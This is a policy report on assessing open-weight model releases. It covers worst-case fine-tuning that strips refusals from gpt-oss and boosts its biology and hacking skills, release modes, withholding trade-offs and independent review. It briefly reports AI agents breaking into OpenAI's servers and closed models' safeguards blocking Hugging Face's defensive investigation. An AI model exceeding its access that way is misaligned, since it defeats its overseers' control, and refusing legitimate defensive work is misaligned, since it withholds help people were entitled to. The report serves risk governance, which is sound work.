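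Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach a high or critical level of risk without any single release clearly increasing it. They therefore recommend considering a model's absolute risk, meaning how dangerous it is in itself, as well as its marginal risk.

One way to stop the drift is to fix the baseline at a certain date and measure every later release against it. In the table, the second release would then fail, since it brings the total addition to 2.4. But if a developer in another country published the second model anyway, an American developer with an equally capable model would fail the test, even though its own release might add nothing to what attackers can do. The fixed baseline would then restrict a developer for a risk that somebody else had created, which the idea of marginal risk was meant to prevent.

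Someone must also choose the date of a fixed baseline. A baseline from before language models existed would hold a new developer responsible for all the harm that earlier developers had made possible, and one from last month would hardly differ from a moving baseline.

It seems better to calculate both figures and use them for different purposes. The moving baseline shows what withholding this model would achieve. The fixed baseline shows how far total risk has risen, and a rise could be a reason to lower the limit for each release or to spend more on defences. A single developer cannot manage total risk alone because it depends on what all the others publish, so an outside body would have to track it.

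It is safer for a developer to compare its model only with models that people can already download. A developer may argue that a rival will publish something just as capable next month, and sometimes that prediction will be right. But every developer in a race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, each will justify its release by pointing to a rival's release that might not otherwise have happened.

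### Why the developer has to test a modified model

After choosing an attacker and a baseline, the developer must measure what the new model can do. The easiest test is to send it harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Wallace and colleagues found that developers of recent open models had estimated possible harm this way. But the test measures only the released version, which a determined attacker may not use.

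OpenAI's results for its open model gpt-oss show that refusals can hide a model's dangerous knowledge. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained a copy to comply and improved its biological abilities, the copy scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

A thorough assessment covers two ways an attacker can modify a model. The attacker can remove its tendency to refuse, which exposes abilities it already has, or train it further in a dangerous field, which can give it new ones. Someone with no malicious intent may also make a model more dangerous by improving its general skill in biology or computer security.

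A developer need not consider attackers who could train an equally capable model from scratch, because they would gain little from the release. Wallace and colleagues therefore assume an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss. Most criminals have far less expertise and money, but such an attacker could share the modified model with them.

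Results from this kind of worst-case test don't predict what most users will do or set a true upper limit on what attackers could do. The developer has better methods today than most attackers, but those methods may spread and become cheaper, and attackers will still have the weights if that happens. The assessment therefore has to allow for techniques that nobody has tried yet.

### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

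OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025 and focused its worst-case tests on the larger model. It described its assessment in unusual detail, so the release is a good example of what a developer can and cannot learn beforehand.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the models and their safety tests, addresses two questions. The first, about absolute risk, is whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The second, about marginal risk, is whether publishing the larger model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

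The team started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and trained it to stop refusing. The resulting model refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on general tests. The team then trained two specialized versions, one on biology and searching the web, and the other on 264 hacking exercises of the kind used in competitions, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

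For comparison, OpenAI used its closed model o3, which it had already judged below High in both fields. In biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker could get by evading the safeguards. The comparison also included three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. It did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. Against the open models it was generally the strongest, though often not by much:

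- **Tacit knowledge:** it was about level with Kimi K2.
- **Finding errors in published laboratory procedures:** it was slightly better than DeepSeek's model, but still short of human experts.
- **Written questions on biological threats:** the difference from all three open models was within the margin of error.
- **Troubleshooting unpublished procedures:** it was clearly better than all of them, and so was gpt-oss before the extra training.

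OpenAI created the last of these tests for the assessment. Specialists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used that were not available online, so a model could not have memorized the answers.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with web access. The comparison left out Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 because they came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so the baseline was out of date before the full assessment ended.

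In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The specialized version may have improved slightly on professional-level exercises, but the change was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 or level with it. The team also ran tests on simulated networks that required chaining several steps together, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of them without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches too early, and training on hacking did not fix them.

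An attacker can try many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them at least once. Someone searching published code for weaknesses could perhaps tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. The company then published the weights.

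The answer to the first question is better supported than the answer to the second. OpenAI used its best training methods to try to make gpt-oss dangerous, and the result was still roughly comparable to o3, which it had judged to be below High. However, if OpenAI had underestimated o3, it would have underestimated gpt-oss too.

The evidence on marginal risk is harder to interpret. OpenAI did not train the Chinese models to be as dangerous as possible, because it lacked the capacity to do so for every model in the comparison. It therefore probably underestimated the baseline and overstated what gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution. However, the finding that another open model already scored "at or near" gpt-oss on most tests is based on the released version of gpt-oss, without web access. This treats the models alike but doesn't test the worst case, since an attacker may be able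 to improve one model more than another. Testing that would require modifying all four models with equal effort.

OpenAI did not run worst-case tests on gpt-oss for self-improvement, the third risk its safety framework tracks, because it thought the model was far below the framework's High threshold. The cybersecurity training included no real, previously unknown software flaws. The tools around the model were fairly basic, and other researchers have shown that more elaborate ones can improve results. The team also did not try to restore the dangerous biology content that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, and doing so might have raised the scores further.

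Outsiders had a limited role in the assessment. Besides the work with SecureBio, OpenAI received comments on the study from METR, an organization that tests advanced models, and from others. OpenAI designed the study, chose most of the tests and made the release decision. Outsiders could improve the assessment, but nothing in the published account suggests that they could have stopped the release.

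The findings are also more than a year old. In 2025 OpenAI could say that no model it had evaluated came close to High in cybersecurity. By June 2026, the US government was restricting two closed models over their reported hacking abilities, and Moonshot claims that its open model Kimi K3 outperforms some leading closed models in certain areas. A developer could reuse OpenAI's method today but would need a new baseline and new results.

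### What Model Risk Bench measures

Few developers could repeat OpenAI's study from scratch, so shared tests would help. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools developed with Microsoft and other companies. The set combines common definitions of risks, tests for them, and further training to correct the weaknesses that the tests reveal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. A user can test a model, retrain it and test it again to check whether the retraining worked.

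The definitions come from a taxonomy by Microsoft and Nvidia with five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. The paper behind the taxonomy divides these into 30 types of risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The paper is for businesses that run open models on their own computers and must supply protections that a closed model's provider would normally handle.

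Nvidia likewise presents the tools as a way for businesses to evaluate models and decide how to reduce their risks. These businesses want their models to behave well and will keep the safeguards in place, whereas a release assessment considers an attacker who wants to remove them. Tests designed for a business can show whether the model is likely to leak a customer's data or give an employee harmful advice, but not how much a hostile user could achieve with a modified copy. Nvidia's announcement also doesn't mention any comparison with a baseline, so Model Risk Bench appears to leave out marginal risk.

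The same applies to a separate ranking of models that uses the taxonomy. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five sets of tests, one of which checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. A model that refused everything would be useless, so the index also rewards answers to harmless requests on the same subjects, though it gives refusals more weight. Artificial Analysis tests open models without external safety filters, which is sensible because an attacker would not install them.

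The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including offensive hacking, self-harm, child abuse, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Artificial Analysis has left data protection, bias and deception for later versions, partly because the right response to such requests often depends on judgement or context.

But the index still measures how readily a model helps, which is the quality an attacker can change most easily. A highly capable model could score very well and become dangerous after a little further training, while a weak model could score very badly without adding anything to what criminals can already do. Microsoft and Nvidia acknowledge in their paper that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections and leave its performance intact.

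Model Risk Bench could still improve release assessments. If developers test the same risks in the same way, new models are easier to compare with existing ones, and someone could run the tests on versions with the safeguards removed. But it matters who maintains the definitions. Nvidia publishes open models itself, and both companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

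### Defences against the added risk

A model that makes an attack easier may also make that attack easier to stop. Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases in which the balance between these effects differs.

In the first case, attackers use AI to find weaknesses in software. Automated tools for this existed long before language models, and defenders also use them so they can repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that open models added little risk here. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

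The second case is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People could already fake such pictures with photo-editing software, but an open image model can be fine-tuned to depict a specific person. Once someone shares that version, people with no technical skill can use it. Some of these models run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added considerable risk and that plausible defences were hard to find. They thought it was too late to stop general image models from spreading, but still feasible to act against people who distribute the pictures or the versions designed to make them.

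The conclusion about software weaknesses has become less certain. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender must guard against all of them, and that defenders cannot yet trust AI tools enough to use them in the most important systems. An early poll of experts suggested that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

An incident in 2026 provides an argument for release. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the safeguards of leading closed models misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open models instead. A developer could fairly count such uses in favour of a release, but one incident does not show how often defenders need an open model or whether they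 need the newest one.

A developer should subtract the benefit of a defence from the harm of its release only to the extent that the release makes the defence possible. Suppose that in the invented example a new security measure, which people could adopt without the release, halves the success rate of every attack. Successful attacks fall from 4 to 2 a year with the existing model, and from 5.2 to 2.6 with the new one. Although 2.6 is less than the original 4, the release still adds 0.6 successful attacks a year, because there would have been only 2 without it.

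An assessment should count only the defences that will be working on the day of release, and treat any that will come later as a reason to consider waiting. A software company may need weeks to repair a weakness that a model finds in minutes, and a laboratory supplier may need much longer to introduce new checks on its customers.

### How well the tests predict real harm

These estimates all rest on tests, and most tests measure something easier than causing harm. A model that answers questions about a laboratory procedure may not help anyone carry it out. Wallace and colleagues say that most of their biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps they were worried about.

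The best evidence on this gap comes from a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of tasks in a biology laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main task, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The models did not provide the large benefit that their scores on written tests might have suggested.

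The result is reassuring but less precise than it looks. If the two groups were about the same size, the percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough calculation suggests that the true effect of AI could be anywhere from a 9-percentage-point drop in the completion rate to a 6-point rise. A 6-point rise would be ten times the increase in the invented example.

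Detecting that smaller increase would require an impractically large trial. For the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 2.0% from one of 2.6%, researchers would need nearly 10,000 people in each group. Developers can therefore almost never measure marginal risk directly when successes are rare. They have to infer it from easier tasks or intermediate steps, and then argue how those results relate to the actual task.

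The trial is also limited to novices and to models more than a year old. It does not show how much a current model would help the same people, or how much any model would help a trained biologist stuck on one difficult step. Zhang's attributes make it clear which attackers the trial covers.

Written tests have problems besides their differences from laboratory work. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, a study of 26 popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), identified 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users. Each of the 26 had a significant weakness in at least one area, such as correctness, consistency or how long its results stay useful. For example, a high score may reflect memory more than ability if the questions have leaked into a model's training data.

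Tests can also underestimate a model, since a poor score may mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not find the right way to bring it out. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

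The tests still have some value. A model that cannot complete simple versions of a task is unlikely to complete the hard ones, and a sudden jump over all existing models is a good reason to look more closely. But a developer should report a range instead of a single number. In the invented example, it might estimate that the new model raises the success rate by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, with a best guess of 0.6. The release would then add between 0.2 and 2.2 successes a year. The best guess of 1.2 is below the limit of 1.5, but the upper end of the range is well above it, and more testing may not narrow the range before the planned release date.

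## From risk findings to a release decision

A developer left unsure by its risk assessment has options besides publishing the weights or keeping the model to itself. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the question is often which release channel suits the model. They wrote the framework for Z.ai, the Chinese developer, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organization.

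### Modes of release

| Mode | What users can do | What the developer keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Nothing | Full control | Nobody outside benefits from the model or checks it |
| Monitored interface | Send inputs and read outputs | Filters, usage records and the power to cut people off | Users cannot study the weights or keep their data to themselves |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train the model further on the developer's servers | Monitoring and the power to cut people off | Users may train some safeguards away |
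| Access for vetted researchers | Examine and modify the weights under agreed conditions | Knowledge of who has access, and control if the weights stay on its servers | Everyone else is shut out |
| Download by approved users | Run and modify a private copy | A list of recipients and a contract with each | The developer cannot monitor or recall the copies |
| Public weights | Run, modify and share the model freely | Almost nothing | The release is permanent |

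These modes differ both in how many people have access and in how much those people can do, so they cannot be ranked on a single scale. An interface might give millions of people limited access, while a research programme might give a few dozen people full access.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post by Thinking Machines, the American start-up that makes the open model Inkling, gives each stage of release a purpose. Early access to an interface lets defenders find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and fine-tuning lets them build tools to detect attacks. Researchers with access to the weights can study how safeguards fail. Monitored public access shows what people try to do with the model.

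The evidence a developer needs depends on which controls will remain at the next stage of release. Before opening an interface, the developer needs to know that its filters and monitoring work, because users can try to get around them but cannot remove them. For hosted fine-tuning, the developer also needs to know what the model can do after further training and whether the developer would notice a harmful training run. Before handing out copies, it needs to know whether the recipients can keep them secure. For public weights, the most important evidence is how a deliberately modified copy compares with the baseline and which defences are already working.

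What a developer learns at one stage of release only partly predicts what will happen at the next. If few people misuse a model through an interface, the model may be of little use to would-be misusers, or the filters may have stopped them. Records of blocked requests are more informative, because the developer can test whether a modified copy of the model would have given those users what they wanted.

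### When a model is too risky to publish

Wilson and Hine compared their proposed assessment to Meta's framework of February 2025. In that framework, Meta (2025) sorted its most advanced models into three levels, according to how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack:

- **Critical:** the attack would not happen without this particular model, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta would stop development.
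- **High:** the model gives significant help but does not make the attack possible. Meta would not release it.
- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant help. Meta could release it.

Meta set no numerical limits because it thought the science of evaluation could not yet support them. Senior managers made the final judgement.

In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to an attack, meaning that it would be a material factor. The consequences sound milder, because "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and even a critical model can go forward if Meta reduces the risk enough.

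The two versions differ less in substance than in their labels. The 2025 version also told staff to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate, and the 2026 version allows deployment only once safeguards have done so. But fine-tuning usually removes safeguards that work on an interface, so a model rated high could probably be released through an interface but not as public weights.

The most promising exception is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, since an attacker cannot recover knowledge the model never learned. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, but a user can still supply the missing information in a document or through a search tool.

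Meta now rates a model for a particular mode of release, so the same model could pass for release through an interface but fail for release with public weights. In cybersecurity, Meta tests models with additional tools, and it also fine-tunes those meant for open release before testing them. If the model can solve at least 75% of the simple hacking exercises in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates that deployment high risk and holds it back until it has run harder tests.

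The new framework also changes the baseline for deciding which outcomes it covers. In 2025 Meta counted an outcome only if nobody could bring it about with existing tools. Meta now excludes general-purpose AI from those tools, so it can no longer leave out a danger simply because earlier AI models already created it. This helps keep the baseline from drifting.

Thinking Machines relies much more on the moving baseline. It mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Its general rule is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step, considering both the model and how well prepared defenders are. The company might therefore withhold a model today and release it later, after software companies have fixed the weaknesses the model can find.

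Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards, so the developer publishes the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with restrictions, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers or an interface.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, so the developer suspends the release.

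A developer sets the thresholds by considering how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can withstand the harm. A release is too risky when the danger from the first three factors exceeds what society can withstand. Tse and colleagues do not quantify any of this, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. They conclude that an open model should reach a danger threshold at a lower capability than a closed one, because its developer has fewer ways to limit misuse after release.

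All three current rules require tests of a modified model, but they provide much less guidance on when to widen access. Thinking Machines admits it has not yet defined what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, how to treat uncertainty, or what should halt the process. Meta's hacking test comes closest to a usable limit, though it only determines whether more testing is necessary.

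### How developers have applied these rules

Inkling did not go through the public stages that Thinking Machines describes. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported at the July launch that the full weights were on Hugging Face and that customers could already fine-tune the model on Tinker, the company's hosted service. The post about staged release came about two weeks later.

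This is consistent with the company's rule, given what it found. Four outside organizations had tested Inkling before release, and versions trained to comply with harmful requests remained comparable to existing open models. But the decision means that Inkling's release did not test whether staging works. Outsiders also had limited material for checking the decision. In *Inkling*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the model card was much shorter than he expected from an American laboratory. Thinking Machines also earns money from Tinker, which gives it a commercial reason to favour hosted fine-tuning as a stage.

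Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is a better example. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and opened an interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. However, Tse and colleagues rely on Z.ai's own statement and do not report what the partners found or what result would have stopped the release.

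Meta has also kept some models closed at first. It withheld the weights of Muse Spark when it launched the model in April. In August it published a different model, Muse Glimmer, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). When version 1.3 came out, Meta still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3, The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reports. Under its framework, Meta must update its published risk report when it moves a model from closed to open release.

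The delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights varies widely. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later, while Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days. Whether a delay is useful depends on what people can do with other models in the meantime.

### What withholding gains and loses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model would cause 3 units of harm through misuse and 2 units of benefit each month. After 4 months, a rival publishes an equally capable model. From then on, people can do the same things whether or not the first developer publishes, so its decision adds no further harm or benefit.

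Withholding the weights avoids 12 units of harm and gives up 8 units of benefit. A staged release that blocks 90% of the misuse and keeps 70% of the benefits avoids 10.8 units of harm and gives up 2.4 units of benefit. The table shows the same calculation with misuse at 1.5 units a month.

| Monthly harm from misuse | Policy | Harm avoided | Benefits lost | Net gain over publishing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
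| 3 | Withholding | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| 3 | Staged release | 10.8 | 2.4 | +8.4 |
| 1.5 | Withholding | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 1.5 | Staged release | 5.4 | 2.4 | +3 |

When misuse is less harmful, withholding does more harm than good, but staged release is still worthwhile. With these percentages, staged release beats immediate publication if the harm from misuse exceeds about 0.67 units a month. Complete withholding beats staged release only if that harm exceeds 14 units a month. The result depends heavily on the assumption that staging can block so much misuse with so little loss.

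The date of the rival's release affects the size of the gain or loss but not its direction. If the rival released after one month, withholding would gain 1 unit instead of 4 in the first case and lose 0.5 instead of 2 in the second. The date could change the decision if the restrictions had a fixed cost. With a set-up cost of 3 units, staged release would be worthwhile over four months, when it gains 8.4 units before that cost, but not over one month, when it gains 2.1.

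Which choice is better can change if attackers find a substitute before legitimate users do. In the first case, suppose attackers steal or copy a similar model after one month, while legitimate users wait four months for the rival's release. Withholding then avoids only 3 units of harm but still gives up 8 units of benefit.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this possibility mathematically. It distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal weights, distil a closed model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organizations, which often have little money. The model compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

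For each policy, Commey calculates

welfare = discounted total of (benefits − harm) over time − one-time loss because nobody can recall the weights

"Discounted" means later effects count for less. Total harm is the harm from opportunistic misuse plus an amount that depends on how far the adversaries' capability exceeds the defenders'.

The central variables are the rates at which adversaries and defenders obtain an adequate substitute while the developer withholds the model. If a group's rate is λ a year, the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it at the start would therefore raise defenders'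 expected capability at the one-year mark more than adversaries'.

Commey's main result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. This does not prove that publication is better, because opportunistic attackers have few other routes and so gain almost the full capability from a release. In a simplified version of the model, faster substitution by adversaries always strengthens the case for publication, but severe opportunistic misuse can outweigh it no matter how quickly adversaries find substitutes.

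Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of cases in the quarter of the range where adversaries found substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9% in the quarter where they found them fastest. The level of opportunistic misuse had a larger effect, as controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases when misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest.

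Commey chose the ranges behind these percentages and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages are not the probability that a policy is right. Controlled access came out best 7.7% of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The model also assumes that adversaries and defenders obtain substitutes independently. This is reasonable for theft or distillation, but not for a rival's open release, which reaches everyone on the same day. The invented example represents such a release better, although it leaves out the differences between groups.

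The model is most useful for judging early access for defenders. A head start protects people only if defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders work at a rate of μ a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's illustrative values (μ = 2.5 for defenders and λ = 0.95 for adversaries), a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. An 11-day head start, the gap for Kimi K3, would succeed about 7% of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries fast (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and a longer one hardly helps. Commey therefore recommends tying publication to milestones such as tested repairs. A developer following this advice would check whether its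 partners had protected their systems before publishing, even if the planned date had arrived.

### Whether vetted copies will leak

If developers give copies to approved users, one of those users may pass a copy on. The restrictions then only postpone public release, while honest people who failed the check get no access. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Contracts are also weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* points out that the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

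Commey's model leaves out leaks from selected recipients, which can greatly change the result in the invented example. Suppose a copy leaks after one month and criminals use it, while legitimate users without approval still wait for the rival's model. If misuse is 3 units, staged release avoids 2.7 units of harm and gives up 2.4 units of benefit, so it loses almost all of its advantage. If misuse is 1.5 units, it avoids only 1.35 units of harm for the same lost benefit, which makes things worse overall.

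One reply is that the risk of a leak depends on the number of recipients. If, for illustration, each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in any month, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak over four months is about 33% with 20 recipients and nearly 100% with 500. A small group of security teams might therefore keep a model private for long enough to be useful, but a programme open to every university probably would not.

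Developers can also make leaks less attractive. They could mark each copy to make it traceable to its recipient, although Tse and colleagues warn that people can defeat such marks with some effort. A very large model is also harder to misuse after a leak. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors to run Kimi K3, according to Commey. But a criminal could rent the processors or wait for someone to shrink the model.

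Vetted researchers can examine and fine-tune a model on servers the developer controls, without downloading it. They then have no copy to pass on, though someone could still steal the weights from the developer. But the developer may see the researchers' work and can cut off their access, which could discourage those looking for embarrassing faults.

Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might in future go only to verified users for approved purposes. That seems reasonable for a model whose eventual leak would be tolerable, since even a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it is a poor choice for a model that would be dangerous in public at any time. Wilson and Hine suggest asking for an institutional email address before handing over a model with chemical or biological capabilities. If those capabilities are serious,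 this check is too weak, because an address shows where a person works or studies but not whether they can keep the weights secure.

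## Independent review of the developer's assessment

A developer that wants to publish a model also sets the danger threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results. It has reasons to want the model to pass, because an open release can attract users, publicity and paying customers for its hosted services. Even an honest developer can get the assessment wrong, because it involves many small judgements and the developer may lean towards release on each of them.

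In the earlier invented example, a developer may publish any model that adds no more than 1.5 successful attacks a year. Suppose a model would actually add 2. The developer makes five choices in its assessment, such as which attacker to assume and how hard to test rival models. Each choice might look defensible on its own, but if each lowers the estimate by 10%, the estimate comes out at about 1.2 and the model passes.

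### How far companies' own rules bind them

A company can limit this problem by committing to thresholds and procedures before it has a model it wants to release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how firmly 12 companies had done so. It scored each company's published safety framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. A company scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if its commitment was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency across companies.

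The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open models, scored 21% and 16%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best company score on each criterion into a composite, which reached 51%. A company with the median score could therefore nearly triple it by copying commitments that its competitors had already made.

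The gap was widest in governance, where the composite reached 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented a position similar to that of an executive risk officer. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry.

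Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' written frameworks, so a score of 18% does not measure how safe a company is. A company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A company could also score well with a threshold that is far too high, because the criteria mostly reward having a commitment rather than its quality. The scoring involves judgement, and the benchmark is deliberately demanding for a young industry. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scores predate the new frameworks that Anthropic and Meta adopted in 2026, and they cover no Chinese developers.

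The vague wording still makes it very hard to hold a company to its framework. If a company promises only to "consider" a pause, a reviewer checking for compliance will hardly ever find a breach. An independent review therefore has to examine the evidence for a release as well as the company's compliance with its own rules.

### What a review involves

Besides the finished assessment, the reviewer needs to know which attacker and baseline the developer chose, and when, so that it can check choices like the five above. It also needs the results of every test, including those the developer left out, and a copy of the model that it can fine-tune. If the model acted as an agent in a test, carrying out a series of steps by itself, the reviewer needs the full record of what it did. Sayash Kapoor, who helped devise the six-step procedure for marginal risk, warns in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S.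 Center for AI Safety* (2026) that when an agent books a flight, a tester who checks only the booking can miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

Developers of closed models worry about handing their weights to outsiders. A developer that is about to publish its weights has less reason to worry, but a leak would matter if the review led to a decision to withhold them. The reviewer could work on the developer's servers, provided the developer cannot restrict which tests the reviewer runs.

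In a few weeks, the reviewer can repeat only some of the developer's tests. Suppose the developer ran 40, and three gave falsely reassuring results that a repeat would expose. If the reviewer repeats 10 tests at random, the chance of including at least one of the three is 59%, and with 20 tests it is 88%. The reviewer would probably do better to start with the tests the decision depends on, such as those in which the model came closest to a threshold.

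For an open model, the reviewer should also fine-tune its own dangerous version, since the developer may not have tried very hard to make one. The reviewer should put the same effort into fine-tuning the baseline models. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI did not have the capacity to do this for every rival model, but a reviewer that serves many developers could modify the leading open models once and reuse the results.

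The public needs to know what the reviewer concluded, but a full report might explain how to misuse the model. California's new law on verifiers sets a reasonable rule for their annual reports. A verifier may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the complete version for five years (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) similarly argues that secrecy should protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

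If the reviewer disagrees with the developer, the law could still let the developer publish the weights as long as it answers the objections in public. The risk of embarrassment might not stop a company that doesn't care about its reputation. The law could instead give the reviewer a veto, or require the reviewer to refer the dispute to a government agency. De Mooy wants government reviews to end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. The developer would receive written reasons and could appeal. A binding review of open weights would probably need such protections in any case, because courts may treat it as a prior restraint.

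Payment can also influence the result. Under SB 813, a developer may pay a verifier at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the findings. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer could still choose a lenient verifier or replace a strict one the following year. An agency could prevent that by assigning the verifier and collecting the fee itself.

### Why the review must come before release

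Nobody can recall published weights, so a reviewer who finds a serious error in the assessment after an open release can only help to warn defenders and improve the next assessment. Thousands of outside researchers may learn more about a model after its release than one reviewer could beforehand, but staged release provides part of this benefit.

The developer has to hold back the weights until the reviewer has reported. A duty to report danger quickly is not enough, as the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, shows. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), the government would license private verifiers to audit AI companies under the bill. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Three days may be quick enough for a model on the developer's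 own servers, but people can download an open model many times in the first hour. Sexton also points out that the bill does not require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it.

### The California and Illinois laws

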